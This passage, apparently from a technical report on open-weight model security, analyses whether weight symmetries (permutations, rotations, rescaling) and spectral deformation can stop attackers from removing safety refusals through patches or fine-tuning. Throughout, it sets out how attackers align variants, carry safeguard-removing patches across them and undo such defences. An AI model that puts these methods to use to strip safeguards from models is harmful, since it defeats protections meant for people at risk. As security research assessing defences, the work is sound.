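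*Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (2019) uses another rule for the scales, adjusting them one layer at a time to make the total size of the weights as small as possible. Only one rescaled version of a network has the smallest total, so every attacker who follows the rule ends up with the same weights.

The rule can be even simpler for Llama's gated units, because their gate weights have no rescaling symmetry. Once the attacker has dealt with the gains and the embedding dimension, sorting the units by gate weights is enough to fix their order. The up weights can be rescaled by a positive or negative factor, so they then need a standard length and sign.

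Sorting units by their first weight works only on copies that haven't been otherwise altered. If the first weights of 11,008 units follow a bell curve, neighbours near the middle differ by about 1/4,400 of the typical weight, so even slight fine-tuning would reorder them. Comparing whole rows is far more robust, because thousands of weights would have to change together to make one unit look like another. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) therefore removes the scales by a fixed rule but aligns the units to a reference network. For networks in general, the rule removes the scales exactly, but the alignment is approximate.

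### Two variants and no original

A developer might try to keep the original secret and release only variants. This gives no extra protection once an attacker has two of them. Suppose that the original layer is W and the two recipients hold P₁W and P₂W. Then

P₁P₂ᵀ(P₂W) = P₁W

P₁P₂ᵀ is also a permutation, so matching one variant directly to the other is the same problem as matching a variant to the original. The attacker never learns P₁ or P₂ separately and doesn't need to. The same argument works for rotations and rescalings.

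In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) give the general form of this rule for any set of networks that can all be aligned at once. For separately trained networks, they found evidence mostly for alignment in pairs, so a permutation that aligns one pair may not work for a third network. Variants of one model always satisfy the rule, because each differs from the same original by a symmetry.

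Canonical forms go further, since they let two people share a patch without either seeing the other's weights. One person puts an unaltered copy into canonical form, makes a patch for it, and publishes both the patch and the conversion rule. Anyone else can then convert their own variant and apply the patch unchanged. Each user only has to run a conversion program once.

### How much change the match can survive

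Recipients often fine-tune their copies, so the attacker may have to match a variant that differs from the reference by more than a symmetry. Guo and colleagues proved a condition under which the match is still perfect. Let W be the base weights of a layer, with one row per unit, and let τ be the change from fine-tuning. Let δ be the smallest distance between W and any reordering of itself:

δ = min ‖SW − W‖, over all permutations S that move at least one row

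If ‖τ‖ < δ/2, weight matching recovers the developer's permutation exactly.

With the correct ordering, the distance between the fine-tuned weights and the base is ‖τ‖. With any wrong ordering, the base weights differ by at least δ, and τ can reduce that difference by at most ‖τ‖, so the distance is at least δ − ‖τ‖. The correct ordering is therefore always closer if ‖τ‖ is less than δ/2. The same argument applies to two fine-tuned variants if the norms of their changes add up to less than δ/2.

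The reordering that changes W least swaps its two most similar rows. Each of those rows changes by the distance between them, so δ is √2 times that distance. In the three-unit example, the closest rows are (1, 2, 2) and (1, −1, 3), which are √10 apart, so δ is √20, or about 4.5. Matching therefore still recovers the correct order after any fine-tuning with a total size below 2.2, and the weights themselves have a total size of only 5.1.

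The condition is much stricter in a large layer, because the total size of the weights grows with the number of units while δ still depends on only two of them. For 11,008 random rows of 4,096 weights, δ/2 is only about 0.9 per cent of the total. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes were roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent of the size of the base weights. They conclude that real fine-tuning satisfies the condition overwhelmingly, but by these figures a change of 1 per cent would fall just outside it.

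The theorem also differs slightly from their attack because its proof uses the distance between rows, whereas the attack uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. The two measures agree if all rows have the same length, so the theorem holds for the attack once δ and τ refer to rows scaled to length 1.

Neither point helps the developer much, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem has to cover the worst possible τ, which leaves 11,006 units unchanged and puts all of its change into making the two most similar units resemble each other. Fine-tuning that spreads its changes over the whole layer can be far larger before any unit becomes hard to recognise.

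### Hiding a unit in noise

How much larger depends on how alike two unrelated units can look by chance. Suppose that each row contains 4,096 independent random numbers from a bell curve. The cosine similarity of two unrelated rows is then close to zero, with a typical deviation of 1/√4,096, or 1/64. When an attacker compares one unit with all 11,008 candidates, the best wrong candidate scores higher than that. The usual estimate for the largest of n such values is

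√(2 ln n) / √4,096 = 4.31 / 64 ≈ 0.07

If one copy contains random noise k times as large as the weights, the cosine similarity between a unit and its noisy counterpart falls from 1 to 1/√(1 + k²). The true match is hidden among chance resemblances only when this similarity falls to 0.07, which requires a k of about 15. If both copies contained independent noise, a k of about 3.7 on each would be enough.

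Statisticians have studied the same problem as database alignment, in which someone tries to link the anonymous records of two databases. Dai, Cullina and Kiyavash (2019), in *Database Alignment with Gaussian Features*, proved that the best method finds every pair correctly if each pair of records shares more than 2 ln n units of information, and that below this level no method can. For rows with correlation ρ in each of d positions, the shared information is −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²). In *Gaussian Database Alignment and Gaussian Planted Matching* (Dai, Cullina and Kiyavash, 2023), they added thresholds for the row-by-row shortcut and for getting nearly every pair right. Putting in 4,096 weights and 11,008 units gives these limits:

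| Method | Result | Noise on one copy, relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score in each row | Every unit correct | Up to about 7 times |
| Linear assignment | Every unit correct | Up to about 10 times |
| Either | Nearly every unit correct | Up to about 15 times |

The theorems describe what happens as the number of units grows without limit, so the figures are approximate for a layer of this size. The figures also use only one of a gated unit's three sets of weights. Using all three sets, which contain 12,288 numbers, raises the 15 to about 26.

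A model would be useless long before its noise reached these levels. Zhang and Goldstein added noise to the embedding matrix of Llama-3.2-3B and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. With noise as large as the weights, the model's score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 per cent, while their matching measure stayed at 99.2 per cent of its maximum. With three times as much noise, the measure was still 93.1 per cent of its maximum.

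All these limits assume that rows are random, which trained rows are not. If the weights varied in only 400 independent directions instead of 4,096, chance similarities would reach about 0.22, and noise about 4.5 times as large as the weights would hide a match. That much noise would still stop the model from working. Noise is also a poor approximation of fine-tuning, which changes weights in a coordinated way and might make some units more alike.

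Units that are nearly identical from the start cause a different difficulty. In *Minimax rates in permutation estimation for feature matching*, Collier and Dalalyan (2013) dropped the assumption of random rows. They found that, with noise σ on each weight and long rows, perfect recovery requires the two closest rows to be a distance of the order of σ(d ln n)^¼ apart. For this layer, that is about 14σ, give or take a constant factor. Random rows lie about 90 times the typical weight apart, well above that distance when the noise is no larger than the weights. No method can tell two identical rows apart at any level of noise.

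The attacker doesn't always need to tell near-duplicate units apart. If two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, a patch meant for one has the same effect on the other. If they are merely similar, patching the wrong one causes a small error in the output. Confusing units with similar incoming weights but different outgoing weights would be a problem for a patch, but the attacker can tell these apart by their outgoing weights, which are also in the file. A few near-duplicates can therefore prevent a perfect matching score without doing much to protect the model.

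### Carrying a patch across

Once the attacker knows the permutation, converting a weight patch is simple. Suppose that a layer has weights W₁ and W₂ in one copy and PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ in the other, and that somebody has made a patch Δ₁, Δ₂ for the first copy. The converted patch is PΔ₁, Δ₂Pᵀ, because

PW₁ + PΔ₁ = P(W₁ + Δ₁)
W₂Pᵀ + Δ₂Pᵀ = (W₂ + Δ₂)Pᵀ

The right-hand sides are the patched first copy with its units reordered, so the two patched copies give the same outputs for every input, apart from rounding. In the small example, the patch for the outgoing weights was (−2, 0, 0), and the swap turns it into (0, −2, 0), the same correction that worked before.

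Low-rank adapters are just as easy to convert. Let C and F be the two thin matrices of an adapter for W, so that the patched matrix is W + CF. If the variant stores PWRᵀ instead of W, the converted adapter is

P(CF)Rᵀ = (PC)(FRᵀ)

The attacker reorders the rows of C and rotates the columns of F without multiplying the two together. The rank stays the same, so a small file stays small. Attention matrices work the same way. For a value matrix, NC replaces PC, and for an output matrix, the adapter becomes (RC)(FN⁻¹).

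If a patch also changes the normalisation gains, multiplying the gains into the next matrix combines that change with the change to the matrix. The attacker therefore has to multiply them in for both the patched and the unpatched model, then take the difference. The result is again a set of numbers to add.

The conversion can be reused. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) applies the same formula to move task vectors from one model to another, and matches the two models only once for any number of task vectors. Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024), in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, compute a permutation from two base models and apply it unchanged to models fine-tuned from them. An attacker can likewise align two untampered copies and reuse the result for every later patch, so the developer's secret adds just one calculation to the attacker's work for each pair of copies.

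This kind of matching requires the two models to have the same shape. According to *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026), aligning weights directly does not preserve a patch's effect when the models have different widths. Variants made by symmetries always have the same width as the original, so this limit does not protect them from matching.

The algebra gives an exact result only if the target is an unaltered variant. If a company has fine-tuned its copy, the layer holds P(W + τ), and adding the converted patch gives P(W + τ + Δ). This behaves just like an unpermuted model with both changes. Whether Δ still removes the safeguards after τ depends on how the two changes interact, which no theorem here covers. The same uncertainty would exist if the developer had given everyone identical weights. For a fine-tuned target, the permutation adds only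 the work of finding P. Experiments are needed to measure how often matching succeeds on real copies and how well patches work on them.

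## Theory and experiments: whether fine-tuning runs differently on a transformed copy

An attacker who doesn't want to convert a patch can rerun the tampering recipe, usually fine-tuning, on the variant. If training goes the same way as on the original, the variant gives no protection against anyone who has the recipe. Reordering units has no effect on training. Rescaling can speed training up, slow it down or make it fail, but the attacker can rescale the weights too.

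### Why reordering makes no difference

Fine-tuning reduces a loss L, which measures the model's error on a set of examples. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and each step of gradient descent moves the weights θ a short way in the opposite direction:

θ → θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Let P be a permutation of the whole list of weights that leaves the model's output unchanged. The loss depends only on the output, so L(Pθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides gives Pᵀ∇L(Pθ) = ∇L(θ), and since PPᵀ is the identity,

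∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ)

The permuted copy therefore has the same gradient as the original, in permuted order. One step on the copy gives

Pθ − ηP∇L(θ) = P(θ − η∇L(θ))

The right-hand side is the original model's weights after one step, reordered by P. The second step starts from two models that again differ only by P, so the same argument applies to it and every later step. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* contains this proof and extends it to training on small batches, provided both runs use the same examples in each batch.

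The network with three hidden units shows how fine-tuning differs from applying a patch. Suppose the attacker trains only the outgoing weights, with a learning rate of 0.01, to make the output for the input (1, 2) equal −4 instead of 6. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for each outgoing weight is the error times the unit's value. In the original, the error is 10 and the hidden values are 5, 0 and 4, so the gradient is (50, 0, 40) and the weights go from (2, 3, −1) to (1.5, 3, −1.4). In the variant, the hidden values are 0, 5 and 4, so the gradient is (0, 50, 40) and the weights go from (3, 2, −1) to (3, 1.5, −1.4). After a second step, both networks output −0.52, which no longer triggers the refusal, so the attacker doesn't need to know that the developer swapped two units.

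Most people fine-tune language models with Adam or AdamW, a close relative that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It does this for each weight separately, so reordering the weights only reorders the averages. In *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) proved that Adam commutes with permutations by treating the two averages as part of the unit they belong to. In *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) add the condition that the stopping rule must not depend on the order of the units. A rule based on the loss or the model's answers meets this condition.

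A tampering recipe therefore needs the same data, the same number of steps and the same computing time on a permuted copy as on the original, and the attacker needs no reference model. Rounding makes the two runs differ in their last digits, as it does when the same model is run on different hardware.

### Exceptions that depend on position

The proof fails if the training procedure refers to positions in the file. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same property to test whether two models share an origin, gives the example of a procedure that sets each unit's learning rate by its index. A recipe that trained only units 1 to 100 would also fail to carry over unchanged. An attacker can easily avoid such recipes, or can match the units first and translate the positions. Optimizers that are themselves trained neural networks probably don't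 commute with permutations either, according to *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, but they are not standard for fine-tuning.

Dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, is a milder exception. If two runs use the same fixed list of units to switch off, the list affects different units in the original and the variant, and the runs diverge. But because the list is chosen at random, the attacker could equally well have got the variant's run on the original with another random seed, so fine-tuning either one produces the same distribution of results. Zhu and colleagues call such a procedure equivariant in distribution, and note that developers of language models typically no longer use dropout.

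The same is true of low-rank adapters. Training an adapter CF usually starts with C at zero and F filled with random numbers. Reordering the rows of the weight matrix reorders the rows of C, which are all zero, so a run with the same seed still matches exactly. If the columns are reordered, the attacker would have to start from FPᵀ to get an exact match. But the entries of F are independent draws from one distribution, so F and FPᵀ are equally likely starting points. One run may go slightly better or worse than the other, but the developer cannot make the variant's runs worse on average by reordering.

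### Rescaling as a change of step size

Rosati and colleagues derived a rule for gradient descent that covers every linear symmetry. Let A be an invertible matrix with L(Aθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Differentiating gives ∇L(Aθ) = A⁻ᵀ∇L(θ), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. A step on the transformed copy is then

Aθ → Aθ − ηA⁻ᵀ∇L(θ)

Multiplying by A⁻¹ translates the result back into the original's terms:

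θ → θ − ηA⁻¹A⁻ᵀ∇L(θ)

The transformed copy trains as the original would with its gradient multiplied at every step by the matrix A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ, called a preconditioner. For a permutation or a rotation, A⁻ᵀ equals A, so the preconditioner is the identity and training is unchanged. If A multiplies one set of weights by c and divides the connected set by c, the preconditioner divides the first set's steps by c² and multiplies the second set's by c².

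A model with two weights, a and b, shows the effect. Its output is ab, the target is 0, and the loss is (ab)²/2, so the gradient is (ab², a²b). Every starting point in this table gives an output of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Starting weights | Gradient | Weights after one step | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2, 0.5 | 0.5, 2 | 1.95, 0.3 | 0.585 |
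| 10, 0.1 | 0.1, 10 | 9.99, −0.9 | −8.99 |

Translating the second row back, by halving the first weight and doubling the second, gives 0.975 and 0.6. The first weight moved by 0.025, a quarter of the original's step, and the second by 0.4, four times the original's step, as the formula predicts. This moderate rescaling made learning faster, but with a factor of 10, the step overshoots so far that the error becomes nine times as large.

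Rotating the embedding dimension can affect fine-tuning more than the formula suggests. The rotation requires all the normalisation gains to equal 1, so it leaves gradient descent unchanged only if the attacker keeps the gains fixed. Rescaling the model beforehand to make the gains equal 1 also changes the step sizes.

Rosati and colleagues point out that when a symmetry acts only on frozen weights, the gradients of all other weights stay exactly the same. Rescaling the query and key matrices therefore doesn't impede an attacker who trains only the feed-forward layers.

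### Adam under rescaling and rotation

The formula covers only plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so its first step moves every weight by about η, whatever the size of the gradient. In the two-weight model, one Adam step from (1, 1) gives an output of 0.81, while a step from (2, 0.5) gives 0.76 and a step from (10, 0.1) gives 0. Rescaling therefore affects Adam less than it affects gradient descent, but the results still differ. To match the original, Adam would have to move the weight of 10 ten times as far and the weight of 0.1 a tenth as far.

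Kim proved that no standard optimizer keeps rescaled copies equivalent during training if they share a learning rate. Where rescaling makes a gradient c times smaller, the update would have to be c times larger, but standard optimizers make it smaller or leave it the same. To keep the copies equivalent with AdamW, the user would have to adjust the learning rate and two other settings separately for every weight.

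Rescaling can have a large effect on later training. Kim trained a language model of 123.8 million weights for 10,000 steps, rescaled its paired matrices by factors that grew with depth, and trained it for 5,000 more steps with a fresh optimizer. Rescaling changed the loss at the restart by less than 0.0001. By the end, the rescaled model had an average perplexity of 24.62 over seven seeds, compared with 20.84 for an unaltered copy. When Kim evened out the sizes of the two matrices in each pair at the restart and every 50 steps afterwards, the average was 20.85.

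This experiment continued training on ordinary text and did not try to remove safeguards. An attacker could still balance a copy in the same way, by scaling each pair until the sums of squared weights are equal. Balancing takes one pass through the file and needs no reference model, because it puts the copy into a canonical form. Kim proved that two copies that differ only by such factors train identically after balancing if the settings are the same. In a test on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, fine-tuning a rescaled copy for 200 steps without balancing changed the most likely next token at 7.3 per cent of positions, whereas the runs were identical with balancing.

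If the developer has put a general invertible matrix between the value and output matrices, a single factor for each pair is not enough, but the attacker can factor the unchanged product OV into two new matrices of balanced size.

Rotations need a separate analysis because Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries after a rotation gives a different result from rotating the squares. Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). Adam's first step is (η, η), apart from the sign. In a copy rotated so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves only the first weight, by η. Rotating that step back gives (0.6η, 0.8η), which is shorter than the original step and points in a different direction.

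Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers that computed the same function but had differently rotated query and key matrices. With Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as much as copies that differed by a tiny random error. By the end of training, their products QᵀK were 56 per cent apart. With plain gradient descent, rotated copies stayed as close together as the copies with the tiny error. Gradient descent and Muon, a newer optimizer, commute with rotations, meaning that rotating the weights before or after an update gives the same result. Adam commutes only with reorderings and changes of sign.

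Two runs can diverge from each other without either learning more slowly. Singh used Adam to train adapters from rotated starting points on text. The resulting adapters were different, but their losses on new text differed by only 0.0008. Two people who run the same recipe on rotated copies may therefore get different adapters that work about equally well.

Other studies found that rotation can make Adam perform worse. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) applied random rotations while training a GPT-2 model of 124 million weights, and Adam did worse the more widely the rotation mixed the weights. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports a similar loss of performance. However, these experiments mixed weights that no symmetry of a transformer can mix, and they trained models from scratch, so they don't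 show that a developer could slow fine-tuning by rotating an attention head or the embedding dimension. If such a rotation did slow Adam, an attacker could switch to Muon or, if they have a reference model, rotate the copy back first.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Rescaling can also distort measurements of how well a model resists tampering. The Deep Ignorance models have 6.9 billion weights. Their developers trained one on unfiltered text and another on text with dangerous biological material removed. They reported that the filtered model resisted later attempts to teach it that material. Rosati and colleagues asked whether this resistance came entirely from the missing knowledge or partly from the scale of the weights.

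They multiplied the query matrices by a constant and divided the key matrices by it, which left each model's output the same to within machine precision. They then fine-tuned all the weights with plain gradient descent on 1,173 questions from WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test that researchers use as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge, and kept another 100 questions for testing. Random guessing scores 25 per cent. The three runs in each condition had 293 updates each and differed only in the order of the questions.

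| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on test questions (%) | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original scale | 68.9 ± 1.8 | 60.0 ± 2.2 | 125 |
| Filtered, original scale | 58.5 ± 5.0 | 45.3 ± 4.1 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 ± 4.4 | 54.0 ± 5.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 ± 7.6 | 42.7 ± 5.4 | 225 |

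At their original scales, the filtered model finished about 10 percentage points behind the unfiltered one on the training questions and 15 behind on the test questions. Rescaling the filtered model removed the training gap and more than half of the test gap. Rescaling the unfiltered model made it take longer than the filtered one to reach 60 per cent.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once the scale of the weights is taken into account. Three runs per condition are too few to support such a broad claim. The rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one on the test questions. The reversal on those questions, 42.7 against 45.3 per cent, is fewer than three questions out of 100 and smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers recorded accuracy only every 25 updates, so the difference between 125 and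 150 updates is a single interval. The slowdown to 225 is much clearer, because the three runs took 225, 225 and 250 updates and no run at the original scale took more than 175.

All the runs used one learning rate, but rescaling changes which learning rate suits a model. In the slowed model, query matrices were 24 times smaller and key matrices 24 times larger, so by the preconditioning formula their steps changed by a factor of 576 in opposite directions. Tuning the learning rate for each condition might shrink the differences or change the ranking, and using Adam might also change the ranking. The runs also ended after 293 updates, too early to tell whether the filtered model would catch up later or level off at a lower score because it lacks the knowledge.

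Two harmless tests by the same group gave similar results. In one, Pythia-14M, a very small model, took between 865 and 1,825 steps to learn 128 random word pairs, depending only on the scale of its query and key matrices. In the other, the researchers removed a small BERT model's ability to tell two news topics apart, then trained it to relearn the distinction. Rescaling cut the relearning time from 280 steps to 25. They used the best of three learning rates for each version, but the best was the highest for both, so the original might have relearned faster at a higher rate. Each test used a single seed.

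Regardless of these numbers, if an attacker can easily rescale a model before training, the developer can guarantee only as much resistance to tampering as the least resistant equivalent copy has. A developer who gave recipients differently rescaled variants would probably make some of them easier to tamper with than others, at least for attackers who train them without rescaling them first. Anyone who measures a variant's resistance at one scale should repeat the test after balancing the variant.

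### Spectral deformation

If rescaling can make training fail, a developer could try to use it as a defence. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed such a method, called spectral deformation, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its input along certain directions. Spectral deformation multiplies the largest of these values by a large number, such as 10,000, and inserts a new layer directly after the matrix that divides them again, so the pair gives the same output as the original matrix.

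Training then fails for the same reason as in the two-weight model at (10, 0.1). The new layer receives enormous inputs, so a small change to its weights greatly changes the output. At a normal learning rate, the updates overshoot and the model breaks down. To avoid this, the attacker has to use a learning rate so low that most weights hardly move.

This is more than relabelling, because the method adds layers to the model. It needs them because the activation functions of most current models don't permit this kind of rescaling between existing layers. The extra layers are visible in the file, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could combine each one with its neighbour. That would restore the original matrix, apart from rounding error.

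The method has almost no effect on the model's performance in ordinary use. The researchers applied it to five random layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, changing 25 singular values in each. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on four standard benchmarks moved by at most one percentage point. The method is also fast, taking less than 15 seconds to treat ten layers of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model.

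The effect on fine-tuning depended heavily on the multiplier. The researchers took a Llama model that had been made to forget the WMDP-bio answers and tried to reteach them at five learning rates, with three seeds each. Without the defence, the model reached 60 per cent accuracy in 26 to 120 steps on average. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run broke down within about 20 steps, where the researchers defined a breakdown as a doubling of perplexity. Fine-tuning gpt-oss with adapters also failed in every run at 10,000, but only in some runs at 1,000. Muon and two other optimizers designed to cope with steep losses did not get round the defence at high multipliers.

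Smaller multipliers could help the attacker. In a test where researchers trained Llama to comply with harmful requests, the undefended model took 293 steps at the lowest learning rate to pass a harmfulness score of 60 per cent. With a multiplier of 1,000, runs either passed that score or broke down after an average of 33 steps, and their average final score was 67 per cent. The researchers expected this, since larger gradients speed up learning until they make it unstable. In this test, it took a multiplier of a million to make every run fail at every learning rate.

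These experiments also show that a resistance score can depend heavily on the attacker's settings. At one learning rate, the filtered Deep Ignorance model reached only 48 per cent on WMDP-bio after 510 steps. At three times that rate, it passed 60 per cent after about 126 steps. Testing only the lower rate would have made the model look far more resistant than it was.

### The limit on slowing an attacker down

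Rosati and colleagues proved that attackers can undo spectral deformation even if they can't merge the extra layers. If the largest singular value in a network of n layers is M, an attacker can reduce it to the kth root of M by splitting each layer into k layers, which adds at most (k − 1)n layers. For example, if M is a million, k = 3 reduces it to 100. If the defender squares the multiplier, the attacker only has to double k. The defender therefore has to increase the multiplier exponentially to keep up with an attacker who increases the number of layers linearly.

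A second theorem extends this to other defences that work by making the loss steeper. Under common assumptions about the data and the activation functions, a developer can make the loss arbitrarily steep only by changing the weight matrices, and the attacker can then apply the same countermeasure.

The researchers deformed every layer of SmolLM2, a model of 360 million weights, which more than doubled its size. To restore normal fine-tuning, the attacker had to enlarge the deformed model by a factor of about 4 for a multiplier of 100,000 and about 10 for a multiplier of 10 million. In the second case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The extra computation could deter somebody with one small graphics card, but not a well-funded group. This amount of computation is an upper limit, because the theorem shows that it is enough but doesn't rule out a method that needs less, such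 as merging the layers.

The method provides no security against determined attackers, so Rosati and colleagues recommend it only where nobody is trying to defeat it. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, but a model protected this way breaks down when someone trains it, so it can't lose them unnoticed. Because the method blocks all fine-tuning, recipients who want to adapt the model to their own work would have to remove the defence first.

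## Experiments: aligning networks that were trained separately

Copies that differ only by a symmetry are the easiest case for weight matching, because some combination of reordering, rotation and rescaling makes them identical. Networks trained from different random weights are much harder to match, because a unit in one may have no counterpart in the other. Researchers have mostly studied this case because they want to merge models. Their results also show how different two copies must be before matching begins to fail, and therefore how much a developer would have to spend to produce copies that attackers cannot align.

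### The loss barrier

Most of these experiments measure success by the loss barrier. Let Θ_A and Θ_B be the weights of two networks with the same shape. Mixing them in different proportions gives a straight line of networks from one to the other:

Θ(λ) = (1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B, with λ between 0 and 1

The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the average loss of the two networks:

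max over λ of L(Θ(λ)) − ½(L(Θ_A) + L(Θ_B))

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks lie in the same low-loss region, or basin, and averaging their weights gives a working network. Using symmetries to move one network into the other's basin is called re-basin.

The network with three hidden units shows how a barrier can arise between two copies of the same model. For the input (1, −2), both the original and the variant with two units swapped output 9. When their weights are averaged, the first two units both have incoming weights (1, 0.5), so both units output 0, as does the whole network. If 9 is the correct answer and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0 for both copies and 40.5 for the averaged network. Matching the units first makes the two copies identical and removes the barrier. A high barrier between unaligned networks is therefore not evidence that they compute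 different functions.

### From optimal transport to Git Re-Basin

Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi introduced optimal-transport fusion in 2020. Their method lines up the units of two networks before averaging them. It pairs units so that the total difference between their weights or activations is as small as possible, and it can split one unit among several partners. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, the method makes a single pass through the network, and when Singh and Jaggi merged several networks, they trained the result further.

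In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks produced by ordinary training can be permuted so that no barrier remains between any two of them. As evidence, they showed that barriers between separately trained networks looked statistically the same as barriers between one network and random permutations of itself. Ainsworth and colleagues object that this would also be true if no permutation could connect separately trained networks. The finding does show that an unaligned variant merges about as badly as a separately trained network.

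Entezari's group searched for good permutations by trial and error, which took days and lowered the barriers only modestly. Git Re-Basin, published in 2022, lowered them much further in seconds. Its three methods are weight matching, activation matching and the straight-through estimator, which trains the permutation itself so that the network halfway between the two being aligned has a low loss. The straight-through estimator gave the lowest barriers, but it was far slower than the other two methods, and their barriers were surprisingly close to its own.

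Ainsworth and colleagues tested the methods on image classifiers of increasing difficulty:

- On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 units. Weight matching took 3 seconds.
- On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, the result depended on width, meaning the number of units per layer. A barrier remained at the standard width of ResNet20, a common image network, but it shrank as the researchers widened the network and eventually reached zero.
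- On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, matching two standard ResNet50 networks lowered the barrier by 67 per cent but did not remove it. Weight matching took 33 seconds.

They also tested weight matching on an easier task that is closer to an attacker's. They scrambled a network with a random permutation and checked whether the algorithm could recover it. In a handful of experiments, the algorithm found the exact permutation after three or four passes over the layers.

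*Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi, 2026) also reports that most existing methods recover an artificial permutation but struggle with separately trained neural radiance fields, networks that each store a three-dimensional scene in their weights. When the networks are trained separately, the similarities between units are noisy and ambiguous, and a wrong pairing in an early layer leads to more wrong pairings in later ones. The paper's method starts with soft pairings and sharpens them gradually, which lowered the barriers.

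### Where permutations are not enough

*Git Re-Basin* reports that its methods failed not only on narrow networks but also on networks early in training, on MNIST networks trained with unsuitable learning rates, and on ConvNeXt, an image network whose design permits few permutations. Some of these failures may be due to the algorithms used. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) connects two VGG-11 image networks on CIFAR-10 without widening them, after adjusting how confident the mixed network's predictions are. It leaves language models to future work.

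Ainsworth and colleagues also built a pair of networks that no permutation can connect. The task is to recognise points whose first coordinate is negative and whose second is positive. Network A checks the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer, while network B does the reverse. Both classify every point correctly. Each network has two hidden layers of two units, so there are four possible reorderings. None removes the barrier, because a permutation cannot move a unit to another layer. The researchers expect the same construction to work in larger networks. To apply it to a trained language model, a developer would have to move computations between layers, which is much harder than reordering the model's weights.

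Matching three or more separately trained networks pair by pair generally produces permutations that are inconsistent with each other. *Model Merging* (2026) avoids this by matching every network to one shared ordering.

None of these failures would stop weight matching from aligning a variant made by symmetry with its original. They occur when no exact alignment exists, or when the best alignment is hard to distinguish from many that are nearly as good.

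### Variance collapse

Even the best match between separately trained networks is approximate, and averaging them weakens the signals inside. Suppose that two matched units have activations with variance 1 and correlation ρ. The average of the two has variance

(1 + ρ)/2

which is 1 if the units agree perfectly but only 0.8 if their correlation is 0.6. The loss tends to grow from layer to layer, so the deepest layers of the merged network respond too weakly to differences between inputs. Keller Jordan and colleagues, who identified this variance collapse in 2022, proposed a repair. After merging, their method rescales and shifts each unit's activations so that their mean and spread match the averages for the two original networks.

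In *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, Sharma and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty this explains. They trained two VGG16 image networks separately on ImageNet, fine-tuned copies of each on different tasks, and aligned the two families with weight matching. They then merged four fine-tuned models by adding their task vectors. The table gives the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the separate fine-tuned models' accuracy.

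| Origin of the four models | Merged without correction | Merged with activations corrected for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Two separately trained bases, aligned by permutation | 45.8 | 85.9 |
| One shared base | 73.0 | 91.0 |

Permutation alone left the models from two bases 27 points behind those from one base. Correcting the activations reduced the gap to 5 points, but this requires data from every task and a separate set of corrections for each. Variants of one model don't need this correction, because their matched units have a correlation of 1.

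The same experiments show that fine-tuning can also make copies harder to merge. When four fine-tuned vision transformers shared a base trained on 14 million images, the merged model kept 95.8 per cent of their accuracy without any correction. With a base trained on 1.2 million images, it kept 62.9 per cent. Sharma and colleagues found that the models fine-tuned from the weaker base had left its basin. Heavy retraining may therefore make other people's patches work less well on a recipient's copy, even if its weights were never permuted.

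### Aligning transformers

Permutations work less well on transformers, whose embedding dimension and attention heads can be mixed in more general ways. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) therefore matches separately trained models using a wider set of symmetries. Its weight matching applies one rotation to the embedding dimension, permutes the feed-forward units, and pairs attention heads by comparing the products QᵀK and OV. Its learned matching starts from this alignment and adjusts it by training, so that mixtures of the two models have a low loss.

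They tested small models with six layers and eight attention heads. The image models had an embedding dimension of 256, and the text models, which follow the design of GPT-2, had one of 512. These are the loss barriers:

| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Text from books |
|---|---|---|---|
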